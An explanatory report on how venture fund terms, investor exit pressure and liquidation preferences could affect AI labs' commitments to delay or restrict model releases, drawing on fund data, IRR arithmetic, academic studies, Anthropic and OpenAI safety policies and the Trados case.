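# Venture fund lifetimes, investor exits and the durability of AI labs' safety commitments

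## How AI labs are funded and what they have promised about delay

AI labs are companies that train large general-purpose AI models. Training is expensive, and the labs have paid for much of it by selling shares, or notes that convert into shares, to outside investors. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed to list its shares in October 2026. Several labs have also made delay commitments, which are public promises to postpone, restrict or withhold the training or release of a model unless certain safety conditions are met.

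A lab's promise to delay can conflict with the way it is funded. Some of its investors owe money to their own investors by a certain date, and if the lab waits, they may have to wait too. Finding out whether this has ever led a lab to release a model sooner than it otherwise would have requires some vocabulary from venture finance, company law and the labs' safety policies.

### How a venture fund works

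A venture fund pools money, buys stakes in young companies and sells them years later. It is usually a limited partnership, which Carta's *The anatomy of a modern fund structure* divides into active managers and passive investors. The passive investors, called limited partners, include pension funds and university endowments. They supply most of the money and can lose no more than they put in. The general partner is the firm that manages the fund and decides what to buy and when to sell. Limited partners have only narrow remedies against it, according to Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025* (2025). So a pension fund that wants its cash back has no claim on an AI lab and can press the lab, if at all, only through the general partner.

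The fund term, or contractual life of the partnership, is typically eight to ten years, and most agreements let the general partner add one or two more, usually a year at a time, according to Carta's *A guide to the limited partnership agreement (LPA)*. In the early years, called the investment period, the general partner calls in investors' money and buys stakes. The later years are for harvesting those stakes through exits, which are events such as a listing or a sale of the company that let an investor turn shares into cash or tradable stock. Some well-established firms avoid the end date with evergreen funds, which have no fixed term.

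The general partner earns a management fee and a share of the profits. A 2% annual fee on a $200 million fund brings in $4 million a year, and many funds cut the fee after the investment period, as VC Beast's *LP vs GP Venture Capital Fund Structure* explains. The profit share, or carried interest, is typically 20% and ranges from 10% to 25%, according to VC Lab (2023). If the same fund made a profit of $400 million, the general partner would receive $80 million at 20%. Carried interest comes from exits, so a general partner with an excellent investment but no exit still depends on fees.

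Investors judge a fund largely by two figures. Distributions to paid-in capital (DPI) is the cash or stock a fund has returned divided by what its investors paid in, so at a DPI of 1x the limited partners have their money back. The internal rate of return (IRR) is a yearly rate that accounts for when money went in and came out, so a later exit at the same price lowers it. A reported IRR can be high based on estimated values alone, while DPI counts only what the limited partners have received. General partners care about both because they depend on raising new funds. A firm normally starts raising its next fund while the current one still has years to run, and it asks many of the same limited partners, who may need the old fund's distributions to pay for the new commitment.

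In practice, a fund's end date is flexible. *How Long Do LPs Wait for VC Funds to Return Capital* (Walker, 2026) uses data from Carta, which sells record-keeping software to funds and start-ups. It reports that after five years, about half of venture funds have returned any money, and only 7–8% have returned as much as investors put in. Of the funds that started in 2017, 16% had done so by the end of 2025. Companies also take a long time to reach an exit. The median start-up raising a Series D round in 2025 was 8.3 years old, and many at that stage are still well short of a listing, according to *VC-Backed Founders Are Signing Up for a Decade or More* (Walker, 2025). Walker called a ten-year plan "optimistic to slightly delusional" for seed investors.

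Walker's 2026 post also places most AI-native companies in funds that started in 2022 or later. A ten-year fund that started in 2022 runs to 2032, or to 2034 with two one-year extensions, so its contractual end was still years away in December 2026. But its managers may already have strongly wanted to show distributions before raising their next fund.

### The other owners

Venture funds are only some of a lab's owners, and at Anthropic they are far from the largest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* that more than 400 venture investors hold its shares, but no venture firm has over 5%. Lightspeed Venture Partners, which led a $3.5 billion funding round in March 2025, owns less than 2%, though that stake is reportedly worth tens of billions of dollars. A fund can therefore make a great deal of money from a stake that gives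 it very little say at the lab.

Of the main types of equity holder, only venture funds usually have a contractual end date, though the others may also want cash by a certain time.

| Holder | Contractual end date | What else can create a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Venture fund | Usually about ten years, plus extensions; none if evergreen | Raising the next fund |
| Corporate partner | None | Its own shareholders; revenue from the lab's products |
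| Sovereign fund | None as a rule | A state's need for money |
| Foundation | None as a rule | Grants it has promised |
| Founders | None | Wealth tied up in one company; pledges to give it away |
| Employees | None | House purchases, tax bills, a change of job |
| Public shareholders | None as a class | A falling price; they can sell on any trading day |

Corporate partners hold the largest stakes in Anthropic. According to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), Anthropic's filings show Amazon with 14.7% and Google with 13.7% after the listing, and Amazon could reach 23.8% by converting its remaining notes. Both companies also rent computing chips to Anthropic, resell its models and sell competing AI (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). Such partners mainly hold Class N stock, which under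 Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has no vote except where the law requires one. Any influence Amazon or Google has over Anthropic probably comes from supplying chips and cloud computing.

Anthropic's seven founders jointly control a company that holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, elects a majority of the board. Employees other than the founders receive a class of stock that carries votes only on a limited set of matters. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing and kept around 240 million. The founders have also pledged 80% of their personal stakes to philanthropy, though the pledge is not legally binding.

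Microsoft owns 27% of OpenAI, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). The Foundation's interests in the company were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it made about $41 million in grants that year, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those grants equaled about 0.02% of its stake, so the Foundation does not need an early exit to pay for them. Sovereign funds can also wait to exit. Singapore's GIC, one of the gainers in Bloomberg reporting that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites, invests on behalf of a state and has no partnership to wind up.

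A shareholder with no fixed deadline to sell can suddenly face one. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic in 2021 and later went bankrupt, and its estate sold a stake of roughly 8% to institutional buyers in 2024, according to *Anthropic's S-1*, a page published by Augment, a firm in the private-share business. The estate had a very strong reason to raise cash, and it was able to do so two years before Anthropic listed.

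### What a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter defines these as for-profit companies whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the company's charter. The benefit named in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good.

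These provisions permit a board to delay a model but do little more. A director satisfies the duty to stockholders if the decision is informed and disinterested and a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve it. Owning shares does not by itself make a director interested. Directors owe no duty to the outsiders whom the public benefit is meant to help, so a member of the public who fears a reckless release cannot sue under these provisions. Stockholders can sue if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion the day after it listed, so $2 million was less than 0.0002% of the company. Almost any fund that owns its shares could meet that threshold, though winning would be much harder.

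On July 29, 2026, a Delaware court tested how far this latitude goes. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that was running short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two of its lenders, which let them raise their stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. In an ordinary corporation, directors who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available for stockholders. The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such single-minded duty, and it dismissed the stockholders' claims (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). An AI lab's board could rely on the same reasoning to turn down a rich offer and wait, although the directors who won this case had given financiers control because the company needed cash.

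### Four kinds of delay commitment

Labs' promises to wait differ in what triggers them and in what the lab agrees to stop. Many require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, which is a dangerous ability the lab has described in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works this way. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The designation requires stronger safeguards, and any delay is a by-product that lasts as long as they take to build.

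A promise to stop training takes effect before there is a product to sell. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced that commitment in February 2026. The nearest current example is a looser one from OpenAI, which wrote on September 28, 2026 that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* contains early guidelines, with a framework still to come. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has paused training and evaluation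 of its most capable models, which shows that a lab can stop but not that it had committed to doing so.

A restricted release gives only some people access to a model or to some of its abilities. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) effective from July 8, Anthropic promises filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and exempts only trusted users from them. A lab can also hold a model at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and external release. Investors have the least to fear from restrictions that let most customers keep paying.

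The remaining kind of promise depends on what rivals do, and the clearest example is in Anthropic's current policy. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's research staff or dramatically accelerate AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is instead strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs.

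Neither promise applies when rivals are close behind and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and since April 2026 its policy has stated explicitly that it remains free to do so, but neither statement commits it to pausing. OpenAI has reasoned along similar lines. In late 2026 it proposed shared thresholds for all leading labs because a lab that holds back alone can fall behind, according to the AI-assisted summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

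### From an investor's deadline to a release

An investor's timetable can weaken any of these promises only if three conditions hold. The investor must face a deadline. The investor must also have some right or influence over the lab: a vote, a board seat, a veto, a debt the lab has to repay, or new money that the lab needs and the investor can refuse. Finally, that influence must change a decision on release or on the training that comes before it.

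An investor's need for an exit can easily fail to put pressure on a lab. A venture fund with 1% of Anthropic may badly want distributions but have no way to hurry the company. Amazon has plenty of ways to do so, but it has no fund term. Threatening to withhold new money is also weak leverage against a lab that already has enough. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash before the listing at $131 billion, but also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so the company still needs outside money or very fast revenue growth.

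An investor who wanted Anthropic to move faster would have to sway or replace some of the people who make its deployment decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the safety policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is good enough and on the resulting deployment plans. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve a decision to go ahead when it rests heavily on the argument that other labs' models already pose similar risks.

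Even if a lab rushed a release after investors set a deadline, that would be weak evidence that the deadline was the cause, because competition can also lead to rushed releases. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A lab whose investors were happy to wait for decades could reason the same way. Showing that investors were responsible requires evidence that the lab would have decided differently if their money had come without a deadline.

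## How a fund's end date makes delay costly

If a lab delays a model and this delays an exit, a venture fund loses something even if its shares eventually sell for the same price, because the money comes later. The fund may lose much more if the money comes after its term has ended, because the general partner may then have to sell the shares cheaply or give them up. Both losses can be calculated with simple arithmetic. It is harder to tell whether they have made fund managers rush the companies they own, and nearly all the evidence comes from ordinary start-ups.

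### What one more year does to a return

Suppose a fund buys shares once and sells them once. At a steady yearly return of r, each dollar becomes (1 + r)^T dollars after T years. If the fund sells for M times what it paid, then (1 + r)^T = M, and solving for r gives the IRR:

IRR = M^(1/T) − 1

A fund that triples its money in five years has an internal rate of return (IRR) of 24.6% a year. If the same payout arrives after six years, the IRR is 20.1%. The limited partners receive the same number of dollars, but the fund looks clearly worse when compared with its rivals. To keep its IRR at 24.6%, the fund would need the payout to grow by 24.6% in the sixth year, to about 3.7 times the amount it invested.

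| Multiple | IRR after 5 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | After 11 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 24.6% | 20.1% | 11.6% | 10.5% |
| 10x | 58.5% | 46.8% | 25.9% | 23.3% |
| 100x | 151% | 115% | 58.5% | 52.0% |

An extra year lowers the IRR of the fund with a threefold gain by 4.5 percentage points after year five, but by only 1.1 points after year ten. A general partner concerned with IRR therefore has the least reason to hurry just when the fund's term is running out, so a rush at the end probably has some other cause. A delay of several years still lowers IRR considerably. Walker points out that a company that sells for $1 billion after 15 years does less for a fund's IRR than one that sells for the same price after 10. A fund that made ten times its money would return 16.6% a year over 15 years, compared with 25.9% over 10.

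A later exit lowers the fund's IRR and can also cut the general partner's pay. According to *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms* (Barrot, 2014), the general partner's share of profits, called carried interest, usually starts only above a hurdle rate of about 8% a year. A fund that took in $200 million at the outset would have to return about $432 million after ten years to clear that hurdle, or about $466 million after eleven. If its only payout were $450 million, the general partner would earn carried interest by selling after ten years but not after eleven.

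### Why an investor may refuse a safer release

An investor can accept that a delay would make a lab more valuable and still oppose the delay. Suppose a lab can either release a model now, with a 10% chance of an accident that leaves the company worthless, or first spend a year on safety work that cuts that chance to 2%. If there is no accident, the shares pay out an amount V soon after release.

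The expected value is 0.90V for releasing now and 0.98V for waiting. Waiting is worth 8.9% more (0.98 ÷ 0.90 = 1.089), but the money comes a year later. To compare the two, an investor divides next year's money by 1 + r, where r is the yearly return the investor requires, called the discount rate.

| Discount rate | Release now | Wait a year | Better for the investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.900V | 0.980V | Wait |
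| 8% | 0.900V | 0.907V | Wait |
| 20% | 0.900V | 0.817V | Release now |

More generally, if p is the chance of total loss now and q is the chance after a year's delay, an investor gains from waiting only when

r < (p − q) / (1 − p)

Here the limit is 0.08 ÷ 0.90, or 8.9%. An investor who discounts at 20% would refuse the delay even if it removed the risk completely. At that rate, a one-year delay can be worthwhile only if the risk of releasing now is more than one in six.

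Venture capital investors normally require returns above 8.9% a year. *Should investors be concerned about 2021 venture funds?* (Dowd, 2026) quotes a lawyer who works with funds, who says many limited partners expect to get back three to five times what they put in. Over ten years, that would be a return of 11.6% to 17.5% a year on the whole fund, including the companies that fail.

The patient investor also has only a narrow preference for waiting. At a discount rate of 8%, waiting is worth less than 1% more than releasing, so the investor would favor release if rivals took even 1% of the lab's value during the year. If the safety work took two years instead of one, waiting would be worthwhile only at discount rates up to 4.3%. But if growth over the extra year made the payout at least 10.2% larger, even the investor who discounts at 20% would agree to wait. AI labs have grown much faster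 than that, though an investor would want to know how much of the growth would continue without the new model.

This comparison leaves out harm to people outside the company. Suppose an accident would also do damage worth 10V to other people. Counting that damage, releasing now is worth 0.90V − 0.10 × 10V, or −0.10V. Waiting is worth 0.98V − 0.02 × 10V, or 0.78V, which is still 0.65V after discounting at 20%. Waiting is far better overall, but the impatient investor would still refuse it because other people bear the damage. Lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers could pass some of the cost back to the company, but shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so once an accident has ruined the lab, any further harm to other people doesn't add to their loss.

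An end date can make a general partner refuse a delay even if their discount rate is zero. Suppose the extra year pushes the exit past the end of the fund's term, and the general partner then has to sell the shares for 30% less than they are worth. Waiting is worth 0.98V × 0.70, or 0.686V, compared with 0.90V for releasing now. The delay doesn't make the company less valuable, but part of that value goes to the buyer.

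All of this assumes the payout depends on the release. A lab can hold back one model while it sells others, and its investors may be able to sell their shares in the meantime. A delay costs a fund nothing if the fund was not going to sell that year and the price recovers before it sells. The cost of delay matters most when a lab needs a new model to support a listing, a sale or a funding round, and a fund is counting on that event for cash.

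### Evidence from ordinary start-ups

Young venture firms have a reason to hurry long before a fund ends, because they need a visible success to show when they raise more money. Gompers (1996), in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry*, looked for signs of this in 433 stock market listings. Companies backed by young venture firms were younger when they listed than those backed by established firms. Their shares were also more underpriced, meaning that the offer price was further below the price once trading began. The young firms had spent less time on the companies' boards and owned smaller stakes, and they timed listings to come before or during their own fundraising. They seem to have accepted a lower price for the shares to build a reputation.

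Pinheiro (2008), in *Venture Capital and Underpricing*, explains early listings differently, arguing that a venture firm can look after only so many companies at once, so it lists some early to make room for new ones. Gill and Walz (2012), in *Going Public*, tested the reputation theory indirectly, using US listings from 1975 to 2010. Of the companies that had venture backing when they listed, 79.9% had left the stock exchange within ten years, including through mergers, compared with 37.2% of the others. If young venture firms were listing weak companies to build their reputations, their companies should have been especially likely to leave. Gill and Walz found instead that companies with experienced, reputable backers left more often. This weakens the theory as an explanation of why weak companies get listed, but it does not overturn Gompers' finding that young firms list companies earlier.

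Even if Gompers is right about the motive, listing a company early is different from releasing a product early. A venture firm may have less reason to press a company once that company has listed.

A fund that is running out of time may also lose interest in a company instead of pushing it. Kandel, Leshchinskii and Yuklea (2011) modelled this mathematically in *VC Funds*, and an earlier version, *Start-up funding inefficiencies due to VC's Limited horizon* (2005), sets out the model in detail. In the model, a fund lasts two periods, but a start-up may need three. Halfway through the fund's life, only the general partner learns whether the start-up is good and whether it is likely to run late. When the fund ends, the general partner has to sell any unfinished start-up to buyers who cannot tell good companies from bad.

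Suppose an unfinished good company is worth $100 million, an unfinished bad one is worth nothing, and buyers, who can't tell them apart, think half of those on sale are bad. They will pay $50 million for either. The general partner gains by keeping bad companies going and selling them as unfinished good ones. A good company that is likely to still be unfinished when the fund ends will sell for only half its value, which may not justify the work of looking after it, and in the model a company without that work always fails. For parameter values that Kandel and colleagues consider reasonable, these bad decisions waste 10–25% of the value the fund could have created.

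A lab that stops for a year of safety work resembles the good company in the model that runs late. But a large lab does not depend on one fund's attention, and buyers know far more about Anthropic, which has published detailed filings, than about a typical start-up. In the model, good companies are also less likely to be dropped when funds of different ages invest together, as they probably do in a company with more than 400 venture investors. And an end date makes the model's general partner too patient with bad companies, so a deadline does not necessarily lead to haste.

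More recent data support the idea that old funds do less for new investments. In *The Lifecycle of Venture Capital Funds*, Haran Rosen, Montag and colleagues (2025) studied 1,043 seed investments in Israeli start-ups, each with a single venture investor, and compared investments that the same fund made at different ages. Each extra year of fund age at the time of investment lowered the chance of a successful exit by up to 5 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 23.5%. Older funds made fewer follow-up investments and were less likely to take a board seat. Time with a fund mattered more in industries that need a lot of capital, which could hurt a small AI lab that takes its first money from an old fund. Founders who had started companies before tended to end up with younger funds, and the researchers think this is because such founders can choose their investors.

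Lenders also consider a fund's age. *Venture Debt*, a study of start-up loans from 2005 to 2024, found that interest rates were higher when the start-up's venture fund would be older when the loan expired. The effect was strongest for funds near the end of their lives. A start-up is a riskier borrower if its main backer may soon be unable to put in more money.

Barrot has the largest sample, with 3,435 North American venture funds and their first investments in 19,607 companies up to 2010. Funds more than three years old chose companies that were on average 3.5 years older than those chosen by younger funds. Within the same fund, the typical age of the companies picked rose by 8–16% between the first and fourth years. Corporate and evergreen funds, which usually have no end date, showed no such change. This is good evidence that the end date is responsible.

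Companies whose backers had more time left also became more inventive by one measure, applying for about half a patent more per year after the investment than companies backed by older funds. Barrot acknowledges that the funds may have picked companies that were already on that path. The study covers only a fund's first investment in each company, so it shows which companies older funds choose to back. An older fund might turn down a lab that expects long delays, but the study doesn't show whether it would press a lab already in its portfolio to avoid them.

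Two of Barrot's other findings suggest that the effect on AI labs could be small. The end date mattered less after technology shares had risen unusually fast, when funds could expect to sell even young companies quickly. In the 2017 version of *Investor Horizon and the Life Cycle of Innovative Firms*, funds with strong early results later chose less innovative companies. A general partner already due a large share of profits has more to lose from a gamble. If this caution carries over to AI, a fund with an enormous paper gain on a lab might welcome a delay that made a ruinous accident less likely.

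The best evidence that a fund's end date can force a decision on a company comes from fire sales. In *Conflicting Fiduciary Duties and Fire Sales of VC-backed Start-ups*, Bian, Li and Nigro found that start-ups sold within a year of their backer's twelfth anniversary went for almost 30% less than similar companies sold at other times. For sales up to two years before or after the anniversary, the discount was about 16%.

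Funds may sell their best companies first, leaving the worst for last. Bian and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for the companies' revenue, and also found that companies sold under pressure had earlier valuations similar to the others'. They concede that some hidden difference in quality may remain. But the buyers' shares did unusually well after these deals, which suggests that the buyers paid low prices. Buyers were also more often from outside the industry, as one would expect if the seller could not wait for the best offer.

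These funds could force a sale because venture investors in ordinary start-ups often control the board, or can take control if the company misses its targets. Directors from different funds may prefer different exit dates because their funds have limited lives, as Yao (2019) describes in *Dream Maker vs. Dream Taker*. No venture fund has that kind of control over Anthropic's board. Selling a company early also doesn't show that the same investors would release a dangerous product early, although a new owner might well do so.

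### How long funds last and what they have paid out

Few venture funds finish on time. An analysis of more than 100 technology funds, published in 2013 by the US trade body the National Venture Capital Association, found that only 7% had ended within the planned ten years. *The New Reality of the 14-Year Venture Capital Fund*, an Institutional Investor article by a senior fellow at the Kauffman Foundation, cites that figure and reports on the venture funds in the foundation's own portfolio. Of these, 45% had passed their tenth year, and 65% of those had lasted more than 12 years. The article suggests that some were at least 18 years old.

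Those figures are about a decade old, and funds have probably not become quicker since. AgFunder's *The Great LP Liquidity Crisis* reports that a speaker at a 2025 conference cited a consultants' analysis of 17,000 funds, which found that 70% of venture funds had run past their initial ten-year term. The venture investor Tunguz puts the time from founding to listing at 12 to 13 years, up from four years two decades ago. If that is right, a fund that backs a company within a year of its founding and waits for it to list will usually need an extension.

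The money comes back slowly too. Carta's data on the funds that use its software show how little the recent ones have paid out.

| Funds started in | Position at | Payouts to limited partners | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | March 2024 | Nearly a third had paid out nothing | Axios |
| 2018 | March 2024 | 57% had paid out something | Axios |
| 2021 | September 2025 | 25% had paid out something; a top-tenth fund had returned 12% of the money paid in | Dowd |
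| 2022 | September 2025 | 15% had paid out something; a top-tenth fund had returned 9% | Dowd |

Axios' *Venture capital is full of distribution deadbeats* (2024) partly blames slow payouts on venture firms that would rather be "founder friendly" than push companies to go public. According to Walker, 33% of the 2021 funds had paid out something by March 2026. That is progress, but most had still returned nothing after about five years. Some delay is normal at that age, since funds usually spend about their first five years investing.

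Slow payouts already make it harder for many newer firms to raise their next fund, according to Carta's *Why VC Is So Hard in One Chart Two Reasons*. Tunguz writes that by the time a firm raises its third or fourth fund, limited partners now want to see distributions before they invest again. A firm that raises a fund about every three years would reach that point six to nine years after its first fund began. For many general partners, the next fundraising is therefore probably a more pressing deadline than the end of the fund's term.

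A stake in a leading AI lab can relieve this pressure. A partner at a venture firm told Dowd that limited partners would probably accept small distributions from a 2021 or 2022 fund that had invested early in a company whose paper value had since risen sharply. High paper returns reassure them that cash will follow. A lawyer who works with such funds said that, as far as she had heard, the funds were not under much pressure in early 2026.

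But the same stake can also make a fund more dependent on one exit. If the fund's other companies have paid out nothing, the AI lab may be the only one that can produce cash before the next fundraising. A one-year delay would hurt a general partner in that position far more than one with ten other companies to sell. The stronger effect probably differs from fund to fund, and no study has measured this among the labs' investors.

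### What lets a fund outlast its term

Kandel and colleagues describe most limited partners as large, diversified institutions with long horizons, which do not need their money back after exactly ten years. They set an end date to control the general partner, who could otherwise keep collecting fees while hiding bad results. If they trust the general partner and like the fund's remaining investments, they lose little by extending it.

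The simplest way for a fund to continue past its end date is to use the one-year extensions that most agreements allow. Barrot read the prospectuses of 24 venture and private equity funds and found that most required a majority of limited partners to approve an extension. People in the industry told Barrot that once the extensions run out, limited partners usually let the firm keep selling the remaining holdings but stop paying the management fee or demand a lower one. So the fund can keep its shares, but the general partner manages them for a smaller fee or none. Barrot concludes that the fund term does constrain general partners. This can be true even though most funds run late, if the constraint works through general partners' pay and reputation.

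A general partner can also give the remaining shares to the limited partners, which lawyers call a distribution in kind. Kandel and colleagues describe this as the standard treatment of unsold holdings when a fund closes. Barrot's contacts said that limited partners were unlikely to accept shares in private companies. Such shares are hard to value and sell, and a pension fund may have nobody to manage them. Listed shares are much easier to distribute because each limited partner can decide when to sell. Anthropic's listing gave its venture investors the option of distributing listed shares, subject to any lock-up. For a lab, a distribution in kind replaces one shareholder facing a deadline with many who face none, though some may sell immediately.

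Another way out is a continuation fund, which the same general partner sets up to buy one or more companies from the old fund. Limited partners can take cash or move their stake to the new fund. The lab keeps a familiar shareholder, whose end date is years further away. But the general partner is on both sides of the deal and could set a price that favors one group of investors over the other. Partnership agreements have often banned or tightly restricted sales to a firm's later funds for this reason, according to Kandel and colleagues.

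A continuation fund gives the general partner more time, but it also restarts the IRR calculation from a higher price. The old limited partners may have bought into a lab when it was worth very little, so they could wait another year and still have a very high return. The new investors, who supply some of the money, pay today's price. If they want 20% a year for three years, the shares have to rise by 73%. A delay in the first of those years hurts them as much as it would hurt any recent buyer, so they have less reason to be patient.

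The cost of running late depends heavily on what the fund still owns. Zhang, Brown and Hu studied 1,400 mature buyout and venture funds and found that the typical fund's returns declined after seven or eight years, although results varied widely. Axios' *Private equity's tail risk* (2025) reports similar findings for buyout funds from the research firm Upwelling. An Upwelling executive said that limited partners often earn less after year ten than US Treasuries were paying. Limited partners in a fund like that gain little by waiting, but if the last big holding is a lab whose value is still climbing, they would give up money by insisting on a sale.

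The fund term is therefore a flexible limit, and it was probably most flexible for funds that owned shares in the leading labs in 2026. It could be much stricter for a small lab with one main backer. If that backer's fund were in its eleventh year, controlled the board and could find no one to buy its shares, a year of safety work might cost the fund most of what it hoped to earn. Industry Ventures' *Time's Up!* (2015) describes many funds from the dot-com boom that were well past their terms and still held meaningful investments, and whose managers were unsure what to do after temporary extensions. A small lab's founders could reduce the risk by asking, before they accept the money, how old the fund is and how much it has left to invest.

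## Liquidation preferences and the choice between selling and waiting

A fund's end date gives its managers a reason to want cash soon. The kind of shares the fund owns can give them another reason, even without a deadline. Venture investors usually have a liquidation preference, a right to receive a set amount from a sale or winding-up before common stockholders get anything. If a company is doing only moderately well, this right can make an early sale better for the investor even when waiting is worth more to the shareholders as a group.

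### What preferred stock gives an investor

Founders and employees mostly hold common stock. Venture investors buy preferred stock, which has extra contractual rights. Laster (2013), a Delaware judge, described the standard terms in *In re Trados Incorporated Shareholder Litigation*, a ruling on the sale of a software company. He cited research that found preferred stock in 94% of US venture financings from 1987 to 1999.

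The preference often equals what the investor paid, which is called a one-times preference. Suppose an investor paid $1 billion for 25% of a lab, and the lab then sells for $2 billion. With a non-participating preference, the investor can take the $1 billion or convert the shares into common stock and take 25% of the price, which is $0.5 billion, so the investor would choose the $1 billion. With a participating preference, the investor gets the $1 billion and also 25% of what is left, or $1.25 billion in total.

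A preference can grow over time. Trados's preferred stock earned an 8% annual dividend, and any unpaid dividend was added to the preference. On those terms, a $1 billion preference would reach at least $1.4 billion after five years, so each year of waiting would leave less of a given sale price for founders and employees.

Seniority matters when a sale brings in too little to cover every preference. If two investors each have a $1 billion preference and the lab sells for $1.2 billion, the senior investor gets $1 billion and the other gets $0.2 billion. If they rank equally, as Trados's preferred investors did, each gets $0.6 billion.

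Some investors also have a redemption right, which lets them make the company buy back their shares, usually after a set date. This is the term most like a deadline, but Delaware law restricts when a company may buy back its own stock, so a lab short of cash might not have to pay.

Vetoes may give investors more power in practice. Trados's first venture investor could block a change of control or an issue of new shares. A lab that wanted to issue shares to pay for a year of safety work would need the consent of any investor with a veto over new shares, though that veto could not force the board to sell the company.

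According to *Carrots and Sticks* (Broughman and Fried, 2013), investors normally lose their liquidation preferences when a company lists, because in practice they have to convert to common stock. A preference can therefore make a sale, but not a listing, more attractive to an investor.

### When an investor gains by selling early

Suppose the same lab can sell today for $2 billion or wait. If it waits, it has a 50% chance of being worth $6 billion and a 50% chance of being worth $0.4 billion. The table shows who would get what, in billions of dollars, if the investor has a one-times non-participating preference.

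| Outcome | Whole company | Investor | Common stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell today | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wait, and it goes well | 6.0 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Wait, and it goes badly | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average from waiting | 3.2 | 0.95 | 2.25 |

For the shareholders as a group, waiting is worth $1.2 billion more than selling, but the investor would receive $50 million less on average and so would rather sell. Discounting the later payout would strengthen that preference.

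The investor gets every dollar of a sale up to $1 billion, then nothing more until the price passes $4 billion, because only then is 25% of the price worth more than the preference. Between those prices, the investor bears much of the risk of a fall in value and gets none of the benefit of a rise. In this example, the conflict exists at any sale price between $0.95 billion and $3.2 billion, where the investor would rather sell even though the company is worth more on average if it waits. Below that range the investor would also rather wait, and above it a sale brings in more than the company's average value if it waits.

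The flat stretch ends where the company's value equals the preference divided by the investor's share. For a one-times preference, this is the valuation at which the investor bought in. If every likely outcome is at or above that figure, the conflict disappears. If all the company values in the example were ten times larger, the choice would be between $20 billion now and even odds of $60 billion or $4 billion. The investor would get 25% of the company's value either way, which is $5 billion from selling and an average of $8 billion from waiting, and so would want what the common stockholders want.

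A participating preference takes more from founders, but it can make the investor more patient. In the original example, a participating investor would get $1.25 billion from selling and an average of $1.325 billion from waiting. The conflict would then exist only at sale prices between $2.3 billion and $3.2 billion, because the investor gets 25 cents of every dollar above the first billion.

In these examples waiting is the riskier choice, but for an AI lab a hasty release may be riskier. Suppose the lab could delay a model and be sure of selling for $2 billion later, or release it now with even odds of $6 billion or $0.4 billion. The sums are the same as before, but now the investor prefers the delay, while founders with common stock would do better on average from the release. A liquidation preference makes an investor wary of large swings in value, so whether it helps or hurts a commitment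 to delay depends on which choice is riskier for the company.

### The Trados case

Trados, a translation software company, began taking venture money in 2000. It grew, but not fast enough for its investors, and by 2004 the directors from the venture firms wanted to exit. One of them, a partner at Sequoia Capital, had told colleagues to expect a "return [of] capital at best". He later testified that his time was better spent on new companies that might become very large.

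The board turned down an offer of $40 million, hired a new chief executive and adopted a plan that paid managers a share of any sale price before stockholders received anything. The company then had a record quarter, with $8.7 million in revenue and $1.1 million in profit. The board sold it anyway, to its competitor SDL for $60 million in 2005.

| Recipient | Without the managers' plan | With the plan |
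|---|---|---|
| Managers and other employees in the plan | – | $7.8 million |
| Preferred stockholders | $57.9 million | $52.2 million |
| Common stockholders | $2.1 million | Nothing |

The plan took about 10% of the sale proceeds that preferred stockholders would otherwise have received, and everything that common stockholders would have received. It also gave the top managers, two of whom were directors, a reason to support a sale that made their common stock worthless. Under the plan, common stockholders would have received nothing at any sale price below about $66.5 million.

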